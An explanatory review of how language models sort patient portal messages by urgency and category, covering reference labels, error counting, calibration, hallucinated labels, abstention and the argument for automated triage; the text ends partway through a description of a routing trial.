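# Errors and bias when language models sort patient messages, and the role of human oversight

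## How patient messages are sorted and how sorting errors are counted

Message triage means deciding how urgent a patient's written message is and who should handle it. Patients usually send these messages through a portal (a website or app tied to the clinic's electronic health record), and for years nurses, medical assistants and clerks have sorted them. Clinics are now handing part of that work to large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can follow a written instruction such as "label this message urgent or non-urgent". Some researchers think a model can sort messages on its own, some want a clinician to check its labels, and some doubt that clinics' usual checks catch enough of the mistakes. All of them need to define a mistake, but clinicians themselves disagree about what counts as one for a good share of messages.

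### From the portal to the inbox

At Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, nurses, medical assistants and administrative staff screen the messages patients send to their doctors' offices and either answer them or forward them to the doctor (Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues, 2025, *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*). Doctors there reply to about a third of message threads from White patients and about a quarter of those from Hispanic patients.

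The arrangement at a cancer centre in Alberta, Canada, is similar but more formal. The portal puts each message into one of two in-baskets, one for advice and one for scheduling, and a nurse whose job title is "in-basket management" reads, triages and answers the messages. Patients may not know this, because Quinn, Caine and Petrovskaya (2025) found in *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal* that, to patients, a message appears to go straight to the physician. Nurses at the centre complained that they had to deal with everything, including questions about scans and treatment plans that they could not answer alone.

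Other clinics use a message pool, a single inbox that several team members work from. Someone still has to open and judge each message, and clinicians often only have time to do so in the order shown on the screen. Apathy, Hicks and colleagues (2024), in *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, interviewed 11 primary care clinicians at MedStar Health and watched them work through their inboxes. Six said they didn't prioritise within the ordinary sections of the inbox. They went from top to bottom because they had to answer everything eventually. The software also had a "Priority Items" section, which most of the clinicians opened first, but only staff could put messages there. An urgent message that an assistant leaves in the ordinary list therefore isn't read until the clinician reaches it in order.

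Message volume is the main reason for automating the sorting of patient messages. Portal messages to clinicians rose 157% during the pandemic, and *Taming the In-Basket*, an account of one academic internal medicine clinic, reports that primary care volume is still well above the pre-pandemic level. *OPTIC* (Santamaria-Pang, Tuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians receive about 40 in-basket messages a day on average, and some receive 150. It also cites estimates that more than half of these messages are administrative and could go to someone else.

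Automatic sorting is older than language models. The simplest systems used keyword rules, which flag any message containing "chest pain", including "no more chest pain". Later systems used classifiers, which learn from thousands of messages that people have labelled. The classifier that Kaiser Permanente Northern California added to its health record in May 2022 was trained on more than 20,000 messages labelled by triage nurses. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) reports on 4.7 million messages from five months of 2023. The classifier marked 7.6% of them "emergent", for faster review. Regional staff resolved nearly a third of the messages they reviewed, before these reached an individual physician's inbox.

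A language model needs far less preparation. It can work from written instructions alone, or from instructions plus a few labelled examples (few-shot prompting). At Johns Hopkins, where the task was only to separate administrative from clinical messages, Santamaria-Pang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was right 65% of the time with no examples and 99% with 200. They then used GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model for everyday use, which reached about 89% accuracy.

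A model can be used at several points in message handling. A second Johns Hopkins project, *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (2026), built a test environment for identifying who wrote a message, separating clinical from administrative content, flagging critical messages, and drafting a reply. In *Development of a Flexible Chain of Thought Framework for Automated Routing* (2024), Gao, Pejavara and colleagues at Duke had a model choose each message's destination. How a clinic uses the label matters as much as which label it asks for, because a nurse still reads a message that is only tagged but may never see one that has been moved into a scheduler's queue.

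A message's category is also separate from its urgency, though software often uses category as a stand-in for urgency. Apathy and colleagues give the example of "logistics", a common category in this research. It includes messages from a patient who needs an appointment today because an illness has flared up, a patient cancelling a future visit, and a patient running ten minutes late. A model could label all three correctly without helping anyone decide which to open first.

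### Messages that do not settle their own label

A message is ambiguous when its text is not enough to determine the right category or urgency. Sometimes the wording is vague. If a patient writes, "I've felt off since you changed my tablets. Probably nothing," then "off" could mean mild nausea or fainting. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) lists similarly vague phrases, including "my heart skips", "since last week" and "the small white pill".

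Other messages are clearly worded but leave out important facts. A patient might write, "My calf is sore and a bit swollen. Can I still run tomorrow?" A nurse would want to know whether the patient has just had surgery, because the swelling could be a blood clot. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, list what patients tend to leave out: how long the problem has lasted, how bad it is, what other illnesses they have, their vital signs, and whether anyone is already treating them. Some of this may be in the chart, but somebody has to ask the patient for the rest.

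A message can also be clear and complete but contain several requests: "Please refill my seizure medicine and sign the school form. Also I blacked out twice on Sunday." Here any single category leaves something out, and the refill desk is the wrong place for the last sentence. This is common. In the Kaiser data 29.2% of messages carried at least two labels, and about 148,000 combined a medication label with the "emergent" one. (Not every double label is a problem; a skin complaint with a photograph attached also counts.)

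Most tests of language models force a single answer. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues tested six models on messages to an epilepsy clinic. Their prompt told the models to pick the category with the most urgent need and, if still unsure, to use "Medical Question / Multiple Topics". There was no such fallback for urgency, which had to be labeled "urgent" or "non-urgent". Zhou and Li let annotators flag a message as having insufficient information, but the flag was not a label, so every message still received a label on a scale from self-care to emergency referral. Forcing a choice makes scoring possible, but it rules out calling the patient, which a nurse would often do.

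### Hallucinated and biased classification

An ordinary error is a wrong label on a message that contains enough information to label it correctly. Filing the blackout message as a refill request is an ordinary error because the message mentions the blackouts. A hallucinated classification is a label that the model gives confidently but the message does not support. Marking the calf message urgent "because the patient reports recent surgery" would be a hallucinated classification, since the patient reported no surgery. So would giving a message a label for a department that is not on the clinic's list.

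Milder versions occur in practice. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* reports that its model attributed messages to a care partner when the patient had written them and had only mentioned a spouse or relative. In Zhou and Li's experiments, up to 2.7% of a model's outputs matched none of the four permitted labels. This figure includes both unreadable outputs and invented categories, which Zhou and Li excluded from the main scores.

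Software can catch a label that is not on the list. An invented reason is much harder to find, and when the prompt forbids explanations, as the epilepsy prompt did, the model gives no reason for anyone to check. A hallucinated classification can still count as correct, as it would if clinicians also rated the calf message urgent, but for better reasons. Accuracy figures therefore don't measure how often a model invents things.

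Classification is biased when errors systematically affect one group of patients or one style of writing more than others. Suppose a model misses one urgent message in ten from patients who write standard English and three in ten from patients who write in slang. Each miss looks like an ordinary error, and if few patients use slang, the overall error rate barely changes. Calculating error rates separately for each group reveals the difference. Human teams are the right comparison, and their handling of messages also differs somewhat between groups. Rotenstein and colleagues found that 68.5% of threads from White patients got a reply within one business day, compared with 63.9% from Hispanic patients. The gap shrank to about one percentage point after adjustment for clinic, neighbourhood, timing and patient characteristics.

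### Where reference labels come from

To count errors, researchers compare the model's label for each message with a reference label, which usually comes from clinicians. The supplement to *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening* includes the instructions given to five epilepsy neurologists. For every message, each neurologist had to choose one category and one urgency level, then rate their confidence from 1 ("I am guessing or unsure") to 5, and could add comments. The single confidence rating covered both choices, so a neurologist who was certain that a message was urgent but unsure of its category could explain that only in the comments.

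The instructions give examples for some hard cases. "I'm out of medication" and "I have a bad rash" are high urgency, while "I think my blood pressure is high, what should I do?" can wait until the next business day. A careful nurse might disagree with the blood pressure example, and another clinic could reasonably set a different threshold. Raters were also told not to raise a message's urgency out of courtesy, so a request for an appointment tomorrow is low urgency.

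The five neurologists practised on 50 messages until their agreement reached a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then labelled 503 real messages. All five agreed on urgency for 76.3% of them and on message type for 66.4%. The number of urgent messages depends heavily on how one combines the votes. All five called 13 messages urgent, a majority called 60 urgent, and at least one called 132 urgent.

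Keeping only the unanimous messages discards the 119 on which the neurologists disagreed. Those are presumably the ambiguous ones, and the models score better without them. This exclusion also leaves only 13 urgent messages, so a single miss lowers the share caught by nearly eight percentage points. Moura Junior and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are "not an infallible gold standard".

Specialists with the same training and instructions disagree partly because facts are missing, and two neurologists can fill the same gap with different assumptions about the patient. They also disagree because "urgent" has no fixed definition. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) found no accepted standard for medical urgency outside emergency medicine, and they note that the working definition varies with specialty, experience and whether the clinic is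 rural or urban. They therefore asked models which of two messages is more urgent, a question that needs no agreed cut-off.

Research teams build reference labels in different ways, and some of these labels are more trustworthy than others. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three physicians labelled each of 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The physicians did not see the models' answers, and at first they did not see one another's labels. A majority vote decided most disagreements and a senior physician decided the rest. Initial agreement on whether a message described a hazard was high (kappa 0.82).

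In Zhou and Li's study, a language model labelled the 300 test messages first, and two researchers then reviewed the labels and changed 38% of them. This is a weaker design than having people label first, because reviewers may keep a suggested label that they would not have chosen themselves. Gatto and colleagues inferred most of their labels from clinicians' replies. If the clinician sent the patient to the emergency department, the message went into the most urgent of six levels. This method captures what clinicians advised in practice, but it relies on a second language model to interpret their replies. None of these methods records what later happened to the patient. A reference label is a judgement, so a model that labels an ambiguous message differently is not always wrong.

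### Counting errors in 1,000 messages

Physicians in the Medicaid study judged 8.25% of the messages hazardous, a share called the prevalence. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent messages that a system flags as urgent, and specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it leaves unflagged. Basu and colleagues set a minimum of 0.80 on both measures for a system working without a physician. They used as a guide the trial of an eye-disease detector, the first autonomous AI diagnostic device that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised.

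Now take 1,000 messages at that prevalence and a system that exactly meets the standard. The halves in the table are averages.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged urgent | 66 | 183.5 | 249.5 |
| Not flagged | 16.5 | 734 | 750.5 |
| Total | 82.5 | 917.5 | 1,000 |

The system catches 66 urgent messages and misses 16.5. The misses are under-triage, meaning a rating less urgent than the reference label. It also raises about 184 false alarms, which are over-triage. Of roughly 250 flags, 66 are correct, so the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) is 26%. Most of the messages a reviewer sees in the flagged pile did not need flagging, even though the system is 80% accurate on both urgent and non-urgent messages.

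The low figure comes mostly from the rarity of urgent messages. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Among the messages on which all five epilepsy neurologists agreed, 3.4% were urgent. At that prevalence, about one in eight of the same system's flags would be correct. Basu and colleagues also had a comparison set of 41 physician-written scenarios, 27 of them hazardous. At that prevalence, nearly nine in ten flags would be correct. Higher prevalence alone can therefore make a system look better on invented cases. Even the Medicaid study's 8.25% is probably high for a whole inbox, because the study excluded messages that were purely about scheduling, billing or refills.

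Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is nearly useless here. A system that labelled every message non-urgent would be 91.75% accurate, compared with 80% for the system in the table, but it would miss every urgent message. Researchers who want a single number often use macro-F1 instead. They combine each category's sensitivity and positive predictive value into an F1 score between 0 and 1 (the harmonic mean of the two), then average the F1 scores so that a rare category counts as much as a common one. The system in the table has a macro-F1 of about 0.64 and the one that labels everything non-urgent has 0.48, so macro-F1 at least ranks them correctly.

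When messages are sorted into more than two urgency levels, the size of an error matters as well as its direction. Telling a patient with an emergency to manage at home is a worse error than sending the message to a clinician who will look at it within 48 hours. Zhou and Li therefore report severe under-triage separately from under-triage in general.

### Why a miss and a false alarm are not equal

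A false alarm means someone opens a message sooner than necessary, while a miss can delay a patient's care by hours or days during a stroke, an infection or a run of seizures. Clinics eventually read nearly every message, so the harm usually comes from delay. It grows if the message has gone to someone without clinical training who answers a scheduling question in it and closes the thread. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) identifies the danger as a plausible, confident response that closes a case before anyone has ruled out the serious possibility.

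The clinic has to judge how much worse a miss is than an unnecessary urgent review, and that judgement determines whether the system in the table is better than the simple alternatives. Suppose one miss is as bad as *k* unnecessary urgent reviews. The system's weighted error total is then 16.5*k* + 183.5, compared with 82.5*k* for flagging nothing and 917.5 for treating every message as urgent. The system beats flagging nothing once *k* is above about 3, a value almost anyone would accept. But if *k* is above about 44, it does worse than treating every message as urgent, which means having a nurse read them all promptly. Doing 44 unnecessary reviews to avoid one miss does not seem excessive for a possible stroke, though it might for a rash.

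A clinic may not have the staff to read everything promptly, and the two-hundredth false alarm may do more harm than the first. The sum accounts for neither possibility. Moura Junior and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which staff who have opened too many false alarms stop responding properly to the true ones, so false alarms themselves cause misses.

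## Why a language model gives an unclear message a confident label

When a patient's message could fit more than one label, a nurse can ask a colleague or phone the patient. A language model usually returns a single label, in the same form it would use for a clear message. Some of this apparent certainty comes from the software around the model, which discards the less likely labels. The rest comes from how developers train and test models, and from facts the patient left out of the message.

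### From probabilities to a single label

To sort a message, the clinic's software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, the permitted labels and the patient's message. Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications*, printed the prompts they tried on 280 messages from a hospital system in central Illinois. The fullest prompt requires three answers in a fixed order: whether the message is urgent, whether it belongs to one category or several, and which of ten named categories apply.

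The model then computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in its answer. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Among K permitted labels, the probability of label k is

p_k = exp(s_k) ÷ [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K)]

where s_k is the score of that label. These probabilities always add up to 1, however badly the labels fit the message.

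Suppose the labels are self-care, urgent review and emergency care, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.41, 0.38 and 0.21 for an unclear message. The first two differ by only 0.03, so a slightly different wording could reverse their order. Zhou and Li ran their models at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes the software always pick the most probable token. At that setting, the unclear message is labelled "self-care". A clear message about a mild cold might get probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and it would receive the same label. If the software passes on only the label, nobody who receives it can tell which message was unclear.

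If the probabilities are accurate, self-care is the wrong label for 59 of every 100 messages like the first one. Choosing the most probable label ignores the fact that both of the other labels call for a clinician soon. Escalating all 100 messages would cause 41 unnecessary reviews, while labelling them all self-care would miss 59 that need a clinician soon. Self-care is therefore the worse choice even if a miss does no more harm than an unnecessary review.

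A clinic that can see all three numbers can fix this with a line of code that adds up the numbers for the labels on each side, but not every supplier provides them. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) obtained token probabilities for GPT-4o but could not get them for GPT-5.

### Invented reasons and invented labels

Some systems also ask the model for a reason. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The template that Zhou and Li used to draft their reference labels puts the label first, then a confidence rating, then one or two sentences of reasoning. Because the label is already written when the model starts its reasoning, the most likely continuation is a justification of that label, whether the label's probability was 0.97 or 0.41.

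When a model gives a reason after its label, it can include an invented fact. For the message about the sore calf, it might write "urgent" and then mention recent surgery because that fits the label, even though the patient mentioned none. Models that write out their working before answering are different, because the working can still change the label. There seem to be no measurements of how often the reasons attached to triage labels are invented.

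The same ordering weakens another safeguard. Zhou and Li's prompt includes a true-or-false flag for insufficient information, but the model writes the flag after the label, so setting it to true cannot change the label.

A model can also make up a label. A list of permitted labels in a prompt is only an instruction, and the model can still write any token in its vocabulary. In Zhou and Li's tests, with each model at its best settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini always gave a valid label, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, failed to do so on 1% of messages. Software that requires an exact match would reject a shortened label, such as "Test Results", which the Illinois study's table of examples uses in place of the prompt's "Test Results Question".

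Developers can instead block every token that doesn't spell a permitted label. This prevents invented labels, but it also forces all the probability onto the permitted ones, so a model that would have written "unclear" has to write one of those.

### A patient who feels "off"

Basu (2026) argues in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that sorting software can be good at spotting a likely heart attack and still fail the woman who says she is "just off". The Illinois prompt shows one way this could happen when a patient writes only, "I just feel off."

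The model must first choose between "Urgent" and "Non-Urgent", and nothing in her message points to an emergency. Under the study's shorter prompt, which covers only urgency, the model should answer yes if a message is medically urgent and "otherwise no", so a lack of information counts as a no.

For the category, the prompt contains the rule "If the message is vague or unrelated, classify it under Other." Her message is vague, so a model that follows its instructions will return "Other", along with "Non-Urgent" and "Single".

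The physicians who labelled the Illinois messages used these categories differently. They put general inquiries with no clear intent under "Question" and kept "Other" for non-clinical, duplicate and misdirected messages, whereas the prompt puts a vague symptom under "Other". If a clinic passes "Other" to a clerk, or opens it last, nobody with clinical training may ask this patient whether "off" means tired or confused. Shifa and colleagues tested their models offline and reported no such case, so this risk is an inference from the prompt's wording.

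The study's data cleaning might have made unclear messages harder to sort. The researchers removed common English words with NLTK, a widely used programming library whose standard list of words to remove includes "I", "just" and "off". The message "I just feel off" would shrink to "feel". The study describes this step for the whole dataset but does not make clear whether GPT-4o received the shortened text.

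Fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples, could fix the mismatch. The fine-tuned GPT-4o learned from the physicians' own labels, so it may have learned to write "Question" despite the rule in the prompt. Its accuracy was very high, but the published figures cover all messages together, so they don't show how it handled vague ones.

Rewriting one line of the prompt would be simpler. Zhou and Li instruct the model to give a vague message with some clinical content the "safest reasonable" label, and to choose a routine visit if there is no usable clinical content. The fallback in the epilepsy clinic's prompt was also a medical category. Both defaults would probably get this patient seen by a clinician eventually, but neither would reveal what was wrong with her.

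### When "not enough information" is one of the choices

One possible remedy is to let the model decline to choose. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests this with 500 reconstructed cases in which the patient's information arrives in stages. At each stage, the model should either ask for clarification or recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. All 11 models in the original test had persistent trouble knowing when to ask.

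*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the four options directly and had them assign a probability to each. The test covered 135 decision points, and at 37 of them the right choice was to ask. GPT-5.6 Sol found 10 of the 37, GPT-5.6 Luna found 4, DeepSeek Flash and Jev, a model built to return probabilities, found 3 each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found none. The models were good at recognising danger, and Sol identified all 26 points that needed urgent care. The study switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so these figures may understate what the models can do when allowed to reason for longer.

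Jev did far better when You and colleagues asked it separately whether the information was sufficient, identifying 36 of the 37 unclear points. But it also flagged 53 or 54 of the 98 points with sufficient information as needing clarification, depending on the response format. A clinic using it this way would phone more than half of the patients whose messages were clear enough. Rewording the question changed Jev's answer at 15 to 17 of the 135 points, so its apparent judgement about the patient depends partly on how the question is phrased.

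The wording of the option to decline also affects how often a model chooses it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions after replacing the right answer with a way to decline. On difficult published cases with three wrong answers left, GPT-5.2 declined about half the time when the option was "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 20% of the time when it was "I need assistance", although declining was the only safe answer in each case. The gap between models' ability to pick a right answer and their ability to reject wrong ones grew with model size. Asking models to write out their reasoning raised the average rate of declining by only 2.4 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the set of questions.

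Tahermazandarani and colleagues found something similar on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 only 19.2%. Other models hardly use such an option. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Microsoft's phi-4 answered about 55% of a set of medical questions correctly and abstained on 1.4%.

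However, the answer-removal tests don't closely resemble unclear messages. The question still contains every fact needed to answer it, and only the list of answers is defective, so a doctor could reasonably refuse to call that "insufficient information". The tests measure whether a model will reject a bad list, which matters when a message fits no category. They are weaker evidence of whether a model will notice that a patient has left something out.

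Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested that more directly by deleting the second half of the patient's last message in 50 conversations. Four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then replied to the shortened conversations. Two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 replies. One found that 52% dealt properly with the missing information, and the other found 70%. Of the 33 different messages in the sample, 14 could still be answered after the deletion. For replies to messages that Afrasyab judged had lost clinical information, the figures were slightly lower, at 46% and 68%.

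### Training that rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025), gives a much-discussed explanation for this reluctance to decline. The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. They compare writing valid statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that a model's error rate on the first is at least about twice its error rate on the second, minus some correction terms. Facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, are the worst case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

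That bound is weak when only a few wrong answers exist, as with a list of four labels. The second half of the argument applies more directly to triage. Developers refine their models against tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". For the message with probabilities of 0.41, 0.38 and 0.21, guessing self-care earns 0.41 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing has the higher average score even when the chance of being right is small. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

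They propose telling the model the penalty in advance. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is one point, so guessing self-care now earns 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18 points on average, which is worse than the zero points for abstaining.

Research on message triage has the same flaw. When a study requires one of four labels and reports macro-F1, a model that would have asked the patient a question gets no credit for it. A clinic that picks its model by this score is partly selecting for a tendency to guess when a message is unclear.

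*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats this account and two others as complementary. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The other attributes hallucination to the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

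The clinical evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributes. Scoring alone cannot easily explain why GPT-5.2 picked "None of the Above" more than twice as often as "I need assistance", because both avoid a wrong answer equally well. One possible reason is that, of the two, only "None of the Above" is ever the right answer in an exam.

These causes don't make confident error inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai paper, points out that no model of any size can answer some questions, but a model can always abstain. Training can also help. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) describes a method for diagnostic reasoning that cut the share of answers that were both wrong and highly confident from 17.4% to 3.1%, though on only 50 cases with five runs each. But training may not be enough. Jev was trained by its maker specifically to give accurate probabilities,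 and it still missed 34 of the 37 points where it should have asked.

### Stated confidence and calibration

Many systems prompt the model for a confidence rating, either as a percentage or as high, medium or low. The model generates this rating as text, and it may not match the probabilities that produced the label. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right answers, Llama 3 8B's stated confidence averaged 97%. The average probability of its chosen answers was 28%, a near-tie like the one described earlier, since four equally likely options would each get 25%.

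A model's confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To check calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of correct answers in each group. The table shows this comparison for 200 invented messages.

| Stated confidence | Messages | Correct labels | Share correct | Gap |
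|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 points |

This model is well calibrated at low confidence but overconfident at high confidence. It gives twenty wrong labels a confidence of 95%. The expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model, is the sum of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, each weighted by its share of the messages: (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.09.

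Tahermazandarani and colleagues found large differences between models on the 500 exam questions with their right answers in place. The last column gives the share of all answers that were wrong but highly confident.

| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% |
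| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% |

GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, but its confidence was a much better guide to whether its answers were right. About a fifth of its errors came with high confidence, compared with more than four-fifths of GPT-4o's. A stronger model can therefore be much less overconfident on questions that have a right answer. But when the right answers were removed, GPT-5's average confidence fell only to 69%, and 18.6% of its answers were wrong with high confidence.

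Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the questions, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers count as a failure. That seems harsh, because the questions had not changed and the models answered them about as well as before, so keeping the same confidence despite a false warning was not a fault. The result suggests that adding a general line about caution to a clinic's prompt will have little effect.

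Calibration on triage itself looks worse. In You and colleagues' test, the calibration error ranged from 0.133 for DeepSeek Flash to 0.317 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.241. A baseline that ignored the patient and always gave each label a probability equal to its overall frequency scored 0.009. It was almost perfectly calibrated but useless, because it recommended non-urgent care to everyone. A good calibration score therefore means little unless confidence is also higher for right labels than for wrong ones.

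Calibration also varies from one task to another. On 453 conversations about emergency referral, where one permitted answer was that emergency care depended on a missing detail, Sol's calibration error was only 0.069. A clinic can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on a published test will be well calibrated on the clinic's own messages and labels.

Confidence is also least dependable in difficult cases, where a clinic needs it most. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a general study, found that confidence rises with accuracy, but overconfidence grows as questions get harder. Models without a reasoning step gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their confidence reports, which suggests rough, habitual estimates more than calculation. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model was slightly underconfident overall,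 but when signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 72.8%. Nine trials are very few, but the pattern is worrying because the average across all conditions hides it.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found stated confidence even less informative. Three models reported an average confidence of 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 across 318 cases, and the figure barely changed on cases that dermatologists found difficult. The models were diagnosing from photographs, so the result may not hold for sorting text. Still, it is a reason not to rely on low stated confidence alone when choosing which messages to send to a nurse.

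### When the fact is missing

Better wording, a usable way to decline and a stronger model can each remove some confident errors, but none can supply a fact that the patient left out. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) distinguishes between information missing from the input and gaps in the model's knowledge, which need different remedies. Training can help a model that doesn't know a drug's side effects, but medical knowledge can't reveal whether the patient with the sore calf has just had an operation.

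Kalai and colleagues leave this kind of error outside their theory because they judge an answer only by the prompt and the response. In their example, someone asks about "phones" but means landlines. An answer about mobile phones is wrong, but neither the question nor the answer shows that.

If 100 patients each write "I just feel off", 90 might be tired and ten might be in the early stages of something serious. Identical messages produce identical probabilities, so at a temperature of zero all 100 patients get the same label. A non-urgent label would miss the ten, while an urgent label would cause 90 unnecessary reviews. A perfectly calibrated model would label every message non-urgent with 90% confidence and be right 90 times out of 100, but it would miss all ten patients who needed help. A stronger model might estimate the 90% more accurately, but it still could not identify those ten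 from the message alone.

Real messages are rarely identical, but many are similar enough for this to matter. Zhou and Li's models did worst on the label for review within 24 to 48 hours, and none of the leading models had an F1 score above 0.341 on it. They suspect that this middle level depends heavily on details patients leave out, such as whether a symptom is getting worse, but they could not separate the effect of missing details from that of unclear label definitions or weak models.

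Recognising the gap still helps, because somebody can then ask the patient about it instead of relying on a wrong label. Shifa and colleagues propose combining messages with data from the health record, which may fill some gaps without a phone call. That would help if the patient feels off because of a new prescription, but not if she fainted this morning and has told nobody.

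## The case for letting the model sort messages on its own

Supporters of automatic sorting compare the model with current practice, in which messages often wait in a queue until somebody with little time decides where they go. A model can't supply a fact that the patient left out, but a nurse who hasn't opened the message yet knows even less. Supporters can also cite studies in which models agreed closely with physicians about which messages were urgent. Some of this evidence is strong, but one of the most impressive figures, from an oncology department, probably overstates what the model can do.

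### Delay and uneven sorting by people

Patient-written messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*. Office visits also rose, so the messages don't seem to be replacing appointments, and clinics have to handle both.

Gatto and colleagues write that clinicians typically have two to three business days to get through all their messages, and that some health systems require an answer within 72 hours. They argue that delay can turn a treatable problem into an emergency visit or a hospital admission.

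A model doesn't have to be very accurate to shorten these waits. Suppose a clinic reads messages in the order they arrive, and an urgent one waits 24 hours on average. The clinic then installs a model. Staff read flagged messages within 2 hours, while everything else slips back to 36 hours. If the model's sensitivity is *s*, the average wait for an urgent message is

2*s* + 36(1 − *s*) hours

The average wait is below 24 hours when *s* is above about 0.35. A model that missed more than half of the urgent messages could therefore still cut the average wait, although the patients whose messages it missed would wait 12 hours longer than before.

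The model needs a much higher sensitivity where somebody already sorts messages. If a nurse has brought the average wait for urgent messages down to 4 hours, a model that replaces the nurse needs a sensitivity of 0.94 to match that. The required sensitivity also rises if a missed message waits longer than it would at the back of the queue. If a scheduler holds it for 200 hours, the model needs a sensitivity of 0.89 to beat a clinic that does no sorting. The hours are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. The argument from delay is strongest where nobody sorts messages now and a clinician will still read the ones the model doesn't flag.

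When people sort messages, they don't always go by medical need. epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026) reports that in many primary care practices a nurse or medical assistant decides in seconds, with little clinical context, whether a message needs the physician. The study it summarises covered messages from 511,020 adults at Mass General Brigham. Medical Economics reports that clinicians replied to 38.7% of messages that opened with their last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. Patients from historically marginalised groups were less likely to hear back from the clinician they had written to. Writing style explained roughly half of that gap, and message content almost none.

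A reply from a nurse may have served the patient just as well, so these figures aren't error rates. But a greeting doesn't show how ill somebody is, and a sorter that ignored greetings would be an improvement. Separate tests are needed to find out whether language models ignore such details.

Letting a model sort messages could also save physicians time. *Asynchronous primary-care messaging in health maintenance organization digital applications* cites a study in which experts classified 2,100 message threads between patients and primary care physicians. They judged 66.6% of the threads unproductive, based on whether each needed a physician's judgement and whether it could contribute to the patient's care. If a model could reliably send those threads to other staff, physicians would get much of their inbox time back. Nobody yet knows how this would affect safety or those staff's workload.

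### A trial in working clinics

2 Minute Medicine's *Natural language processing (NLP) model sped up patient message management* describes a test of automatic routing on live messages by Anderson and colleagues. A clinician labelled each of 40,000 messages as urgent, clinician, refill, schedule or form. The team trained a model on these messages and used it at four outpatient sites. They compared 469 conversations that the model had routed with 402 that it had not, all from the same sites and the same two weeks, and found that staff handled the routed messages faster.

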